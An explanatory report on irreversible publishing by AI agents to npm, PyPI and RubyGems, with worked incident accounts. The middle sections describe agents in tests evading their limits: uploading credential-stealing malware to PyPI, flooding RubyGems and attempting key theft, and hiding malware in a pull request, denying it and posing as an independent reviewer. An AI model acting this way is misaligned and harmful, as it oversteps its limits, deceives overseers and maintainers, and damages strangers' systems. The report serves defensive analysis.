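# Irreversible publishing actions by AI agents in shared software registries

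## How package registries work and what an agent does when it publishes

A package registry is a public service from which programmers' tools download ready-made code. The best known are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. Programmers now rarely write a whole program from scratch, because packages already exist for tasks such as parsing dates or connecting to a database, and one command fetches them. Each published version of a package is called a release. *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), published by the security foundation OpenSSF with the organisations behind the main registries, forecasts over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or more than a billion an hour.

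For most of those downloads, nobody chooses the specific release. An AI agent that can upload to a registry can therefore put code on the machines of people who have never heard of it.

### From upload to install

Take cosmiconfig, an npm package that other programs use to find their settings files, and suppose its maintainer wants to put out version 8.4.0.

A maintainer needs an account. Anyone who logs in to the npm website can create a new package and so become its maintainer (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022, *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*). PyPI requires only basic registration and a confirmed email address (*PyPitfall*, 2025). Only an existing package's maintainers may add a version to it.

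The upload also needs a publishing credential, which shows the registry that the publisher is authorized. A person uses a password plus a second factor, such as a security key. Automated systems can't press a security key, so in 2020 npm introduced tokens, long secret strings that let them publish without the second factor (GitHub, 2020). Anyone who steals a token can also publish with it. GitHub, which owns npm, plans to stop tokens that skip the second factor from publishing directly around January 2027 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

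The favoured replacement for long-lived secrets is trusted publishing, in which the maintainer names one automated workflow and the registry issues it a short-lived token for each upload. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 of its projects used the method by the end of 2025, and that it accounted for over 20% of that year's file uploads. Trusted publishing doesn't require a person to approve each release, but npm offers staged publishing, which holds an upload in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. Package owners can still allow direct publishing.

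The upload is a single archive file. Sejfia and Schäfer report that the npm registry places few restrictions on what the archive contains. A link to the public source code is optional, and the maintainer does any building before the upload, so the code people install may differ from the code they can read on the project's page. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) found little or no review before publication at PyPI, npm or RubyGems. Registries have since added automatic checks (PyPI now flags new project names that appear to imitate existing ones), but staff do not read each release before it is published.

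Once the registry lists version 8.4.0, other people's tools can pick it. Which of them will do so depends on how each project declared its dependencies. A dependency is a package that another package or program needs and installs automatically, directly or through other packages. Projects usually declare a version range rather than one fixed version. The convention behind the ranges, semantic versioning, gives each release three numbers: a change in the first warns of incompatibility, a change in the second announces new features, and a change in the third means only bug fixes. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, set out npm's notation, which works like this for cosmiconfig:

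| A project declares | Releases it accepts | Does 8.4.0 install? |
|---|---|---|
| ^8.3.5 | 8.3.5 up to, but not including, 9.0.0 | Yes |
| ~8.3.5 | 8.3.5 up to, but not including, 8.4.0 | No |
| 8.3.5 | that release only | No |
| >=5.0.0 | 5.0.0 and everything later | Yes |

npm writes the first form by default when a programmer adds a dependency, and at install time it takes the newest release inside the range. An install that takes the newest allowed release, instead of one fixed in advance, is an unpinned install. The arrangement has a good purpose, because a security fix reaches every dependent project without anyone lifting a finger. But the version number is only the maintainer's word. An attacker can label a hostile release as a bug fix, and He and colleagues note that attackers often do, since that label spreads furthest.

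The installer then works through each dependency's own dependencies. In a sample of popular GitHub projects, He and colleagues found a median of 11 direct production dependencies and 150 indirect ones, which few project owners could list in full.

The code can finally run at two points, during installation and when a program first imports (loads) the package. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare scripts that run during installation, according to figures in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), but these scripts have run with the user's full privileges, which include reading that user's files and saved passwords. Version 12 of the npm tool, released in July 2026, runs dependencies' scripts only if the project has approved them; pnpm, another installer for the same registry, made that change in January 2025, according to Robert's check of the release dates. Blocking install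 scripts does not stop the package's main code from running when a program imports it. On an automated system that installs a project and then tests it, installation and import may be seconds apart.

### Why new releases install with nobody looking

The standard way to avoid picking up new releases automatically is a lockfile, a file in which the installer records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency it chose. Later installs can use the same versions, which keeps out cosmiconfig 8.4.0 until someone updates the file. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, checked 4,859 active GitHub projects and found that 81.4% stored a lockfile with their code. The share ranged from 99.7% for Go projects to 0.9% for Java projects built with Gradle. They looked only at projects with at least ten contributors and 300 changes, so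 the figures exclude smaller and less careful ones.

Lockfiles also protect less than one would expect from the 81.4% figure. If a lockfile conflicts with the declared version ranges, npm's ordinary install command silently overrides it, and only the stricter `npm ci` stops with an error. Pipenv, a Python tool, ignores the lockfile on an ordinary install. More important, a lockfile protects only the project that owns it. When people install a published package, their tools ignore the package's lockfile and resolve its version ranges afresh.

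Pinning a project's direct dependencies to fixed versions does little to stop new releases from entering automatically. In a simulation of 20,000 npm packages and GitHub projects, He and colleagues replaced every version range in each project's own declarations with a fixed version. The median number of links in the dependency graph through which a new release could enter automatically fell only from 65 to 60, because almost all of these links came from ranges in other people's declarations.

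Build systems do much of the installing. These services, such as the widely used GitHub Actions, copy a project onto a fresh machine, install its dependencies, test it and often publish the result. A code change or a timer can start a build with nobody present. Because each build starts on an empty machine, it may download every dependency again. LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free* reported that when registry operators appealed for money in 2025, they named automated build systems, dependency scanners and short-lived containers among the heaviest downloaders. Build machines are also attractive targets for malicious code, since many hold the credentials for publishing the project's own packages.

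Other tools actively look for new versions. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, proposes a change to a project when a dependency has a newer release. Since July 2026, it has waited until a release is at least three days old because, according to GitHub, attackers count on reaching as many projects as possible before anyone notices.

So a release can reach a stranger's machine without anyone but its maintainer making a decision about it. The stranger's project was set, perhaps years ago, to accept a range of versions, and a scheduled build installs the new release because it falls within that range.

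### How an AI agent comes to hold publishing rights

Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an AI agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model produces text, and a surrounding program treats some of that text as requests to edit a file, run a command or open a web page. The program carries out these requests and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces its next request. A publishing action is any step in this loop that makes code available for others to install. An agent with a command line and a valid credential can publish with a single command, no longer than the one that runs the tests.

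Some agents get the credential through release automation. For *GHAgentCI* (2026), Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues searched about 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found 6,345 whose build workflows had at some point included a coding agent. Most of the current workflows review proposed changes (38.4%) or sort incoming reports (34.4%), so agents that publish are at most a minority of this group. Among workflows where an outside comment or report can start the agent, only 19% specify what the agent's access token may do to the repository. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) lists release assistance among the jobs such agents do and notes that an agent may inherit any external credentials the workflow holds.

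An agent can also publish without handling a credential. npm's documentation includes a sample workflow that installs, builds, tests and then publishes a project whenever someone adds a version label beginning with "v" to its code. An agent with permission to add such a label has, in effect, permission to publish. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls the general pattern "privilege amplification", in which the agent may run in a sealed container while the workflow it triggers runs with production credentials. An audit of the agent's publishing rights that only checks its container for tokens will miss this route.

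Coding assistants are a more everyday case. They work on a programmer's own computer, where the programmer may already be logged in to a registry. Anthropic's assistant, Claude Code, has a manual mode that asks the user before most commands and an auto mode in which a second model reviews them instead, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto mode is now the default on most of the company's subscription plans. The second model is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and publishing fits that description well. But a publishing action is hard to recognise from the outside. By default, the assistant may send changes to any branch, or parallel line of work, in the current repository except a side branch with a name like "release" or "production",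 according to Anthropic's documentation. A rule based on the names of side branches wouldn't catch publishing in projects that publish automatically from their main branch, as some do.

An agent with internet access and a working email address may be able to obtain publishing rights for itself, since registries give accounts to almost anyone. Anthropic found that this happened in one of the 2026 incidents, during a security test whose faulty setup had connected a model to the internet. The model opened its own PyPI account and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed.

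### Two senses of "reversible"

If an agent mistakenly deletes a file on its user's computer, the loss may be permanent and serious. But it affects only one owner, who chose to run the agent, knows which machine to check, and may have a backup.

A maintainer or the registry's staff can usually withdraw a mistaken release, which stops new installs from that registry. Each registry has its own rules about who may remove what. Publishing is therefore largely reversible in terms of the registry's contents.

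Withdrawing a package from a registry does not uninstall it from the machines that already have it. Duan and colleagues treat removal from the registry and removal from those machines as separate operations, and count only the first as basic. If the code copied a password, the owner has to replace it, and replacing it does not undo anything a thief has already done with it. Sejfia and Schäfer write that when the npm packages eslint-scope and event-stream were compromised in 2018, staff removed the bad versions quickly once they knew of them, but people had already installed those versions several million times.

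A flawed release can also stay installable after its official removal, because many organisations keep private copies of the packages they use so that their software still builds if a registry drops one. *X.js* (2026), a research collection of known flaws in npm packages, uses a private registry to keep each package its tests need, even if npm later removes it. The researchers set up the registry because, in 37 cases, npm no longer offered the flawed version when they came to collect it.

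Publishing a harmful package also differs from deleting a file in that the person responsible may be unable to find out who was harmed, so an agent cannot simply contact everyone affected. Duan and colleagues had to estimate how widely certain malicious packages had spread from records of internet address look-ups.

### Why a registry is a commons

A registry is a commons that many people depend on, few maintain, and almost anyone can add to. PyPI has over a million registered users and handled an average of 81,000 requests a second in 2025. It hired its first support specialist, Maria, in July 2024, when requests to recover lost accounts were four months behind (Maria, 2026, *Dispatch from PyPI Land*). According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, one full-time safety employee and a handful of volunteer administrators dealt with more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, with help from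 outside reporters. OpenSSF says registries generally rely on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers.

Uploads to package registries keep growing. PyPI gains nearly 900 new packages a day in 2026, and OpenSSF attributes part of the pressure on registries to AI coding agents, which speed up both the use and the production of packages. An agent's operator benefits from a quick release and pays almost nothing to make it. If the release is bad, the small teams that run the registries do most of the work of finding and removing it, and whoever installed it first suffers the damage.

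## Cases in which AI agents published to real registries

In May 2026, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems in two days. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing uploaded malware to PyPI. A week later, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the same model tried to persuade a stranger to accept malware into an open-source project. The agents took these actions as steps towards other goals, and as far as anyone has disclosed, nobody had asked them to publish.

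### The mlflow-ui upload to PyPI

The model was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic had set it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the network. Anthropic's prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the practice machines online.

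According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model found setup instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it. It also wrote that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, concluding that the environment was staged because it did not recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections and the machines' clocks read 2026, although both the authorities and the date were genuine.

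The model needed a confirmed email address to open a PyPI account, and it first tried to get a phone number so that it could sign up for an address. To pay for the number, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried credentials for online payment services. When that failed, it met the requirement with an address from a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic said a human participant would probably have realised by this stage that the exercise had become real.

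The model published three versions of a package called mlflow-ui, presented as part of MLflow, a popular tool for managing machine-learning projects. The code ran both at installation and on import. According to OSV's malware record *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), it copied the machine's environment variables, where automated systems often keep passwords, then fetched more code that searched for databases.

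Fifteen outside systems installed and ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials back to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. The model had no information about the company when it uploaded the package. When other automated scanners began installing the package, the model misidentified them as scripted characters in the exercise.

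Anthropic wrote that the package was available for roughly an hour, but PyPI's log shows a shorter time. Hakan (2026) reported in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that according to the log a user created mlflow-ui at 11:27 UTC on July 18. Within 18 minutes, PyPI placed it in quarantine, which blocks installation while the registry reviews a package. OSV's record has a publication time of 11:43, which is consistent with the log. Anthropic may have counted the time until PyPI deleted the package, but users could no longer install it from PyPI once it was quarantined. The exposure time, from the upload of a bad release until the registry stops serving it, was therefore less than a third of what Anthropic reported. Unless someone installed the package from a private copy, all fifteen installations happened in those 18 minutes.

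Hakan found 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard Python installer. This is also roughly consistent with 15 affected systems, since one machine may download more than one version and not every download leads to an installation.

The real mlflow package had 778,243 downloads on the same day, and Hakan estimated that if 1% of them had gone to the impostor, it could have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials. This comparison probably overstates the danger of the name mlflow-ui. Build systems do much of the downloading, and they install packages by the exact names in a list of dependencies, so they wouldn't install mlflow-ui in place of mlflow. The model had taken the name from a fictional company's paperwork, so presumably no real project depended on it. The obscure name may have limited the number of victims as much as PyPI's speed did.

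PyPI blocked the package within minutes, but Anthropic did not learn for six days that its own model had uploaded it. Anthropic began searching its evaluation runs on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. It told those organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30, without naming the package. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

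Outsiders identified the package. A member of an online group that hunts for traces of AI agents, known as Boyd, pointed to mlflow-ui in a post on September 6, and Hakan then confirmed it. OSV revised its record on September 9 and now attributes the package to Anthropic's agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) still gives July 30 as the incident date because Anthropic had not said when the upload took place.

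### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" mistook the real internet for a simulation.

By August 31, Anthropic had also partly blamed the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It suspected that they had engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting new evidence to preserve a convenient belief, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their environment was real.

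In the full assessment, published on September 9, Anthropic withdrew its July account of what the models had believed and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now considered the PyPI upload the most worrying of the incidents, partly because the model still took offensive actions when researchers reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

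The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model only accepted a false statement, a sealed network and an accurate prompt would fix the problem. If it tends to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, an agent with legitimate publishing rights might also explain away a failed test or a warning that a release isn't ready. Anthropic has acted on both possibilities. It now asks outside testers to verify that a network is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. It has also expanded the training meant to correct the models' behaviour.

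The September assessment also corrected the number of incidents. The AI agent that carried out the July search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from security tests, training and other internal work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

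The search was wide, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The search did catch this upload, but it is less clear whether it would have caught a less conspicuous one with an equally persuasive explanation.

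METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. It does not appear to have published findings on the PyPI case. For now, the account of that case relies on Anthropic's own reports, the registry's records and the 1,022-page transcript that Anthropic released.

### The RubyGems flood

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reconstructs the earlier case from the packages that the agents left behind. The first package appeared on May 5, and the agents submitted more than 2,000 on May 11 and 12. RubyGems closed registration to new users on May 12 and described the traffic as a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm a service. According to IsDown (2026), which archives status notices, the flood had stopped by May 13. By then RubyGems had blocked the accounts responsible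 and withdrawn more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on May 16. Existing users could install and publish packages throughout.

Estimates of the flood's size vary widely. The security company Mend, in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, put it at tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts, many times the figure from Kitts and colleagues. The RubyGems figure is easier to reconcile with theirs, since RubyGems counted packages it had withdrawn and they counted submissions they attributed to the agents. Mend may have included unrelated spam, but nobody has explained why its figure is so much higher.

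The packages' purpose was unclear at first. Socket, a security company that examined a group of them in May, found that they contained pages from the websites of Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth councils in London. The pages were public meeting calendars, agendas and committee listings. Socket considered several explanations, including spam, a trial run for self-spreading code, and an automated scraper using the registry for storage. It told reporters that many of the packages had "little or no download activity", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026).

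Kitts and colleagues concluded that the agents were most likely uploading packages as a roundabout way to scrape web pages, because their tasks required them to look things up on the web. A separate site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, and the agents' packages contained scripts that ran on its servers during the build. The scripts fetched the council pages, and the agents' code then published the results inside further packages. One agent left a comment in its code that began "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark".

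On May 12 the agents also tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems' servers to obtain other users' publishing keys. According to RubyGems (2026), the older type of key never expired and let its holder publish new versions of every package the owner maintained, withdraw existing versions, and add or remove owners. With a stolen key, an agent could have published updates that other people's tools install automatically, rather than only packages that nobody had heard of.

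Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack* reports that RubyGems found no evidence that the agents succeeded in stealing anything. Adlam also cites the Ruby developer Aaron Patterson, who read the agents' code and saw that it used a key already in the package when it failed to find another. A later upload therefore doesn't prove that the agents had stolen anything. RubyGems fixed the flaw on July 9, about two months after the attempts, and revoked the old keys.

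### Who ran the RubyGems agents

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents varies in strength. Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them 100% AI-generated. This suggests that a language model wrote them, but doesn't show which company's. Hundreds of the package names contain "oai", fifteen packages list "oai" as their author, and one gives a contact address beginning with "openai", but an impostor could have typed all of these.

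The agents' habits are harder to fake. Earlier in September, the same researchers had reported that agents working on timed look-up tasks had shared answers by posting them on a little-used German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the packages that agents uploaded to RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages fetched different files of a similar kind, and 1,397 packages mention a page-fetching service that the wiki agents used heavily. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) found this resemblance the most convincing part of the case.

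In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", and said it was still reviewing what they had done during training and evaluation. "Benign" fairly describes looking up council agendas, but not the attempts to steal keys, which the quoted statement does not mention. OpenAI's confirmation largely settles who was responsible, though RubyGems says it cannot establish this from its own evidence. Kitts and colleagues could not tell why the agents chose this method because they had no access to the agents' reasoning.

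The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about its role. Willison thought OpenAI had either failed to find the episode in its own logs or found it and kept quiet. In either case, the delay mattered because RubyGems could remove packages and block accounts but could not shut down the system producing the packages. The agents published five more packages on May 26 and 27 and another 83 on June 18, after the registry had reopened.

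### The UK test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times on seven models in July. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

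Most of the 17 belonged to one long effort by a single agent that was trying to get into a machine in AISI's practice network. The agent searched online for anything connected with the exercise. A keyword led it to a real project on GitHub and from there to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the records of the agent's own machine. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent planned to get malware into this developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry it to the target machine. Neither the developer nor the software was connected to the test.

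The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or refuse, on a project called myNetwork and hid the malware behind a working bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the change and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied this and rewrote its earlier changes to remove the evidence. It then used a second account, posing as an ordinary user of the software, to say that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the endorsement would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical paper, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

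Nothing was merged, and the maintainer closed the pull request on security grounds, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects. A suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment to study it, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

AISI discovered this activity on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It ended every run within an hour of the alert. It later found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. The agent had also left accounts that later agents found and reused. By early August, AISI had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported.

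The exercise's design contributed to this behaviour. In some runs AISI had supplied the wrong prompt, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The PyPI exercise had no solution within its intended limits. But flaws in the task don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Uploading compared with asking a maintainer

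The three cases differ most in what the agents had to get past before their code could reach anyone else.

| | mlflow-ui on PyPI | RubyGems flood | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before code went live | An account | Accounts | A maintainer's approval |
| First effective response | Quarantine within 18 minutes | Sign-ups closed on May 12 | A student's public warning |
| Known effect on installers | Code ran on 15 systems | No infections reported | None, as nothing was merged |
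| Who bore the cost | The installers, above all one security company | RubyGems staff, would-be new users and RubyDoc.info | The maintainer and the student |

A slow check before publication protected users better in these cases than a quick one afterwards. PyPI responded in 18 minutes, far faster than anyone did in the UK test, but the package was already live and fifteen systems had run its code. The agent in the UK test kept up its campaign for 34 hours, but nothing went live during that time, so people had time to argue and change their minds.

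The check was far from secure, however. A bystander spotted the malware first, and Demir told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts had made him doubt his conclusion. AISI wrote that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had merged the change, the project's release process would have built the malware into its installers and passed it on to everyone who downloaded them.

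Maintainers have accepted code from agents without knowing it. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent under the name Kai Gritun that opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects within two weeks of creating its account in February 2026. Maintainers merged several, including some in widely used projects. The code met their standards, so this was not an ordinary failure of review, but a maintainer's approval is very little evidence of who wrote the code or whether the author was an agent.

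The number of uploads was a poor guide to the damage. More than 2,000 packages on RubyGems led to no reported infections, while three versions of one package on PyPI gave a model access to a company's database. The RubyGems packages did harm because there were so many of them, which took up a small staff's time and shut out new users for four days. Checking only whether each package was dangerous to install would have missed most of that harm.

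### What the cases can show about ordinary use

All three cases came from tests or internal runs, and none is enough to estimate a rate. AISI ran the exercise 43 times with Mythos 5 and 35 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from one connected effort, so 17 divided by 43 would be a poor estimate of how often a run goes wrong. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by 481 million transcripts would be no better, because the model had no route to the internet in most of those transcripts.

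The conditions in the PyPI and UK cases were also unusual, because the task was to break into computers and the testers had removed the filters that normally accompany the models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its generally available model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the upload.

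The RubyGems case is a reason not to take too much comfort from that. OpenAI described the tasks as benign, yet the agents uploaded thousands of packages, ran code on another organisation's servers and tried to steal keys. The models were not Anthropic's, and OpenAI has not said what safeguards were in place, so the case doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about Claude. But it does show that an agent can misuse a registry without being told to attack anyone, apparently just because something blocks its access to an ordinary piece of information.

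It is also unclear how many similar cases have gone unnoticed. mlflow-ui was listed in a public malware database for weeks before anyone outside Anthropic connected it with an AI agent, and the RubyGems agents were unusually easy to trace because they put "oai" in so many names. An agent that published one plausible package containing a careless mistake would leave few of the signs that exposed these cases.

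The cases provide the least evidence about the situation that should matter most in everyday work, where an agent has legitimate rights to a package that many people already use. The agents on PyPI and RubyGems used new accounts and published under names that hardly anyone had reason to install. The myNetwork agent came closest to reaching an existing project's users, but the maintainer refused it. The count of fifteen affected systems comes from a package with no established users, so it doesn't indicate how much damage a bad update to a popular package would do.

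## How one release spreads to other machines and other packages

A bad update to a package that people already use spreads much faster than mlflow-ui did. In March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling many companies' language models through one interface. They had obtained the project's publishing token through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The releases copied passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined the releases.

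### Installs of a single bad release

Three quantities give a rough forecast of how many installs a bad release will get:

installs ≈ r × u × T

Here r is how many times a minute people and build systems normally install the package. The unpinned share, u, is the fraction of those installs that take the newest allowed release, and T is the exposure time in minutes.

For LiteLLM, r and T are known, and PyPI used them to estimate u. It reports 15 to 20 million installs in a normal week, or about 1,700 a minute on average (r). At that rate, the package would get about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes (T). The bad releases were downloaded 119,000 times, so u is about 46%. PyPI gives a range of 40–50%, which is sensible because the range in weekly installs alone could put u anywhere from 39% to 53%.

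Nobody observed u directly, so any errors in the other numbers also affect it. If the attack fell in a busy part of the day, the true share was lower. PyPI also counted the bad versions together, so a machine that fetched two of them appears twice. The 46% figure is a fair estimate for LiteLLM on that day but a poor one for packages in general.

At 46%, the bad releases were downloaded about 780 times a minute. The first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. If PyPI had withdrawn the releases then, the total would have been about 62,000 downloads. Withdrawing them after five minutes would have kept the total to about 3,900. Both calculations assume a steady download rate.

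A five-minute response would not keep the number of bad downloads small for the most heavily used packages. On September 8, 2025, an attacker took over the npm account of a developer known as Qix and published bad versions of 18 packages, including debug and chalk. *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*, by the cloud security company Wiz, puts the exposure at about two hours. Two other security companies published download figures. Aikido reported that the packages together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week, or 258,000 a minute, and JFrog estimated 2.6 million downloads of the bad versions. These figures imply a u of only about 8%, but at nearly 22,000 downloads a minute, the bad versions would still have had about 108,000 after five minutes, nearly as many as LiteLLM's had in two and a half hours.

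The difference between 8% and 46% may come from how people install these packages. Projects mostly install debug and chalk as indirect dependencies and may have a lockfile, while many people probably install LiteLLM directly by name. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the figure for debug and chalk uses estimated downloads and a rounded exposure time.

A package with a new name starts with r at zero, because no existing project depends on it. Its installs come from scanners and from people who mistake it for something else or follow someone's instructions. mlflow-ui was installed fifteen times in 18 minutes, or less than once a minute. PyPI says most of the malware it receives arrives as new packages.

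The effects of the same upload command can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on which package it updates. An agent can look up r before it publishes, because download counts are public, but it cannot know T in advance.

### From downloads to victims

PyPI's figure of 119,000 is the number of archive file downloads from its servers. A project that runs its tests forty times in an afternoon, each time on a fresh machine, may account for forty of them. Scanners and private mirrors also download releases without an ordinary user waiting for them. The figure can also undercount people, because a company's mirror may download a release once and pass it on to hundreds of employees.

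Counts of affected repositories, machines and organisations differed widely in Shai-Hulud 2.0, an npm attack in November 2025. The malware posted what it stole in public GitHub repositories, so researchers could examine the data. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* found more than 12,000 distinct machines behind more than 29,000 repositories. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* identified 1,195 organisations from about 30,000 repositories, or one for every 25. The number of organisations is a minimum because researchers may not have traced every machine to its owner.

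Much of the repetition came from build systems. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) estimates that only 23% of infections occurred on developers' own machines. Most of the affected build machines were short-lived containers, and each new build could post the same data again.

The harm from an install also depends on what is wrong with the release. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov, 2026) distinguishes whether a program depends on a flawed component from whether it ever reaches the flawed code. If an agent publishes a careless bug in a rarely used function, most projects that install the release may never run that function. The LiteLLM malware ran on installation, regardless of what the project later did with the library. The installs formula therefore overstates the harm from an honest mistake much more than the harm from malware.

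### Packages beneath thousands of others

Keyv is a small npm library for storing values under names, and it gets about 154 million downloads a week. Most of the people who install it have probably never heard of it. According to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, 1,703 packages depend on it. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, traces the most common route to keyv, which begins with ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. ESLint needs file-entry-cache, which needs flat-cache, which needs keyv.

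The download figures fit that route. flat-cache gets about 150 million downloads a week and file-entry-cache about 148 million, both within 4% of keyv's total. One would expect totals this close if a single popular tool at the top of the chain brought in nearly all the installs.

In 2019, Zimmermann and colleagues described how much influence individual packages and maintainers had over the rest of npm. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, reconstructed the direct and indirect dependencies of about 1.08 million packages, roughly a quarter of the registry. Of these, 61.3% had at least one dependency, and 21.6% had a known security flaw somewhere in their dependency network.

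Of the 1,515 flaws in the study, the seven most frequent accounted for a quarter of these cases and the top 23 for half. These were known vulnerabilities rather than planted malware, but a malicious release spreads through the same links. The study doesn't measure how many machines such a release would reach, because it gives a package nobody uses the same weight as one with millions of users.

Estimates of potential reach also need careful reading. After the attack on debug and chalk, Exiger's *How a Single Compromise Threatened 34% of npm* estimated that more than 20 million packages were at risk. Robinson and colleagues report that npm had about 3.9 million package names and 36.4 million versions in September 2023, so Exiger was presumably counting versions. Its figure also includes everything that could have picked up a bad release, while the 8% estimate for u suggests that most installs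 during those two hours did not pick one up.

### When an infected machine can publish

A worm is malware that spreads copies of itself without a person directing each step. When it spreads through a package registry, it searches each machine that installs it for publishing credentials. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* describes a worm that automatically published malicious versions of every package it could reach with the npm tokens it found. Those releases then spread to the packages' users, some of whom have publishing credentials too.

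The installs formula extends to this case. One infected package gets r × u × T installs. Let q be the share of installing machines that hold a publishing credential the worm can use, so that the worm obtains r × u × T × q credentials. If each credential reaches k packages, the average number of packages that one infected package goes on to infect is:

R = r × u × T × q × k

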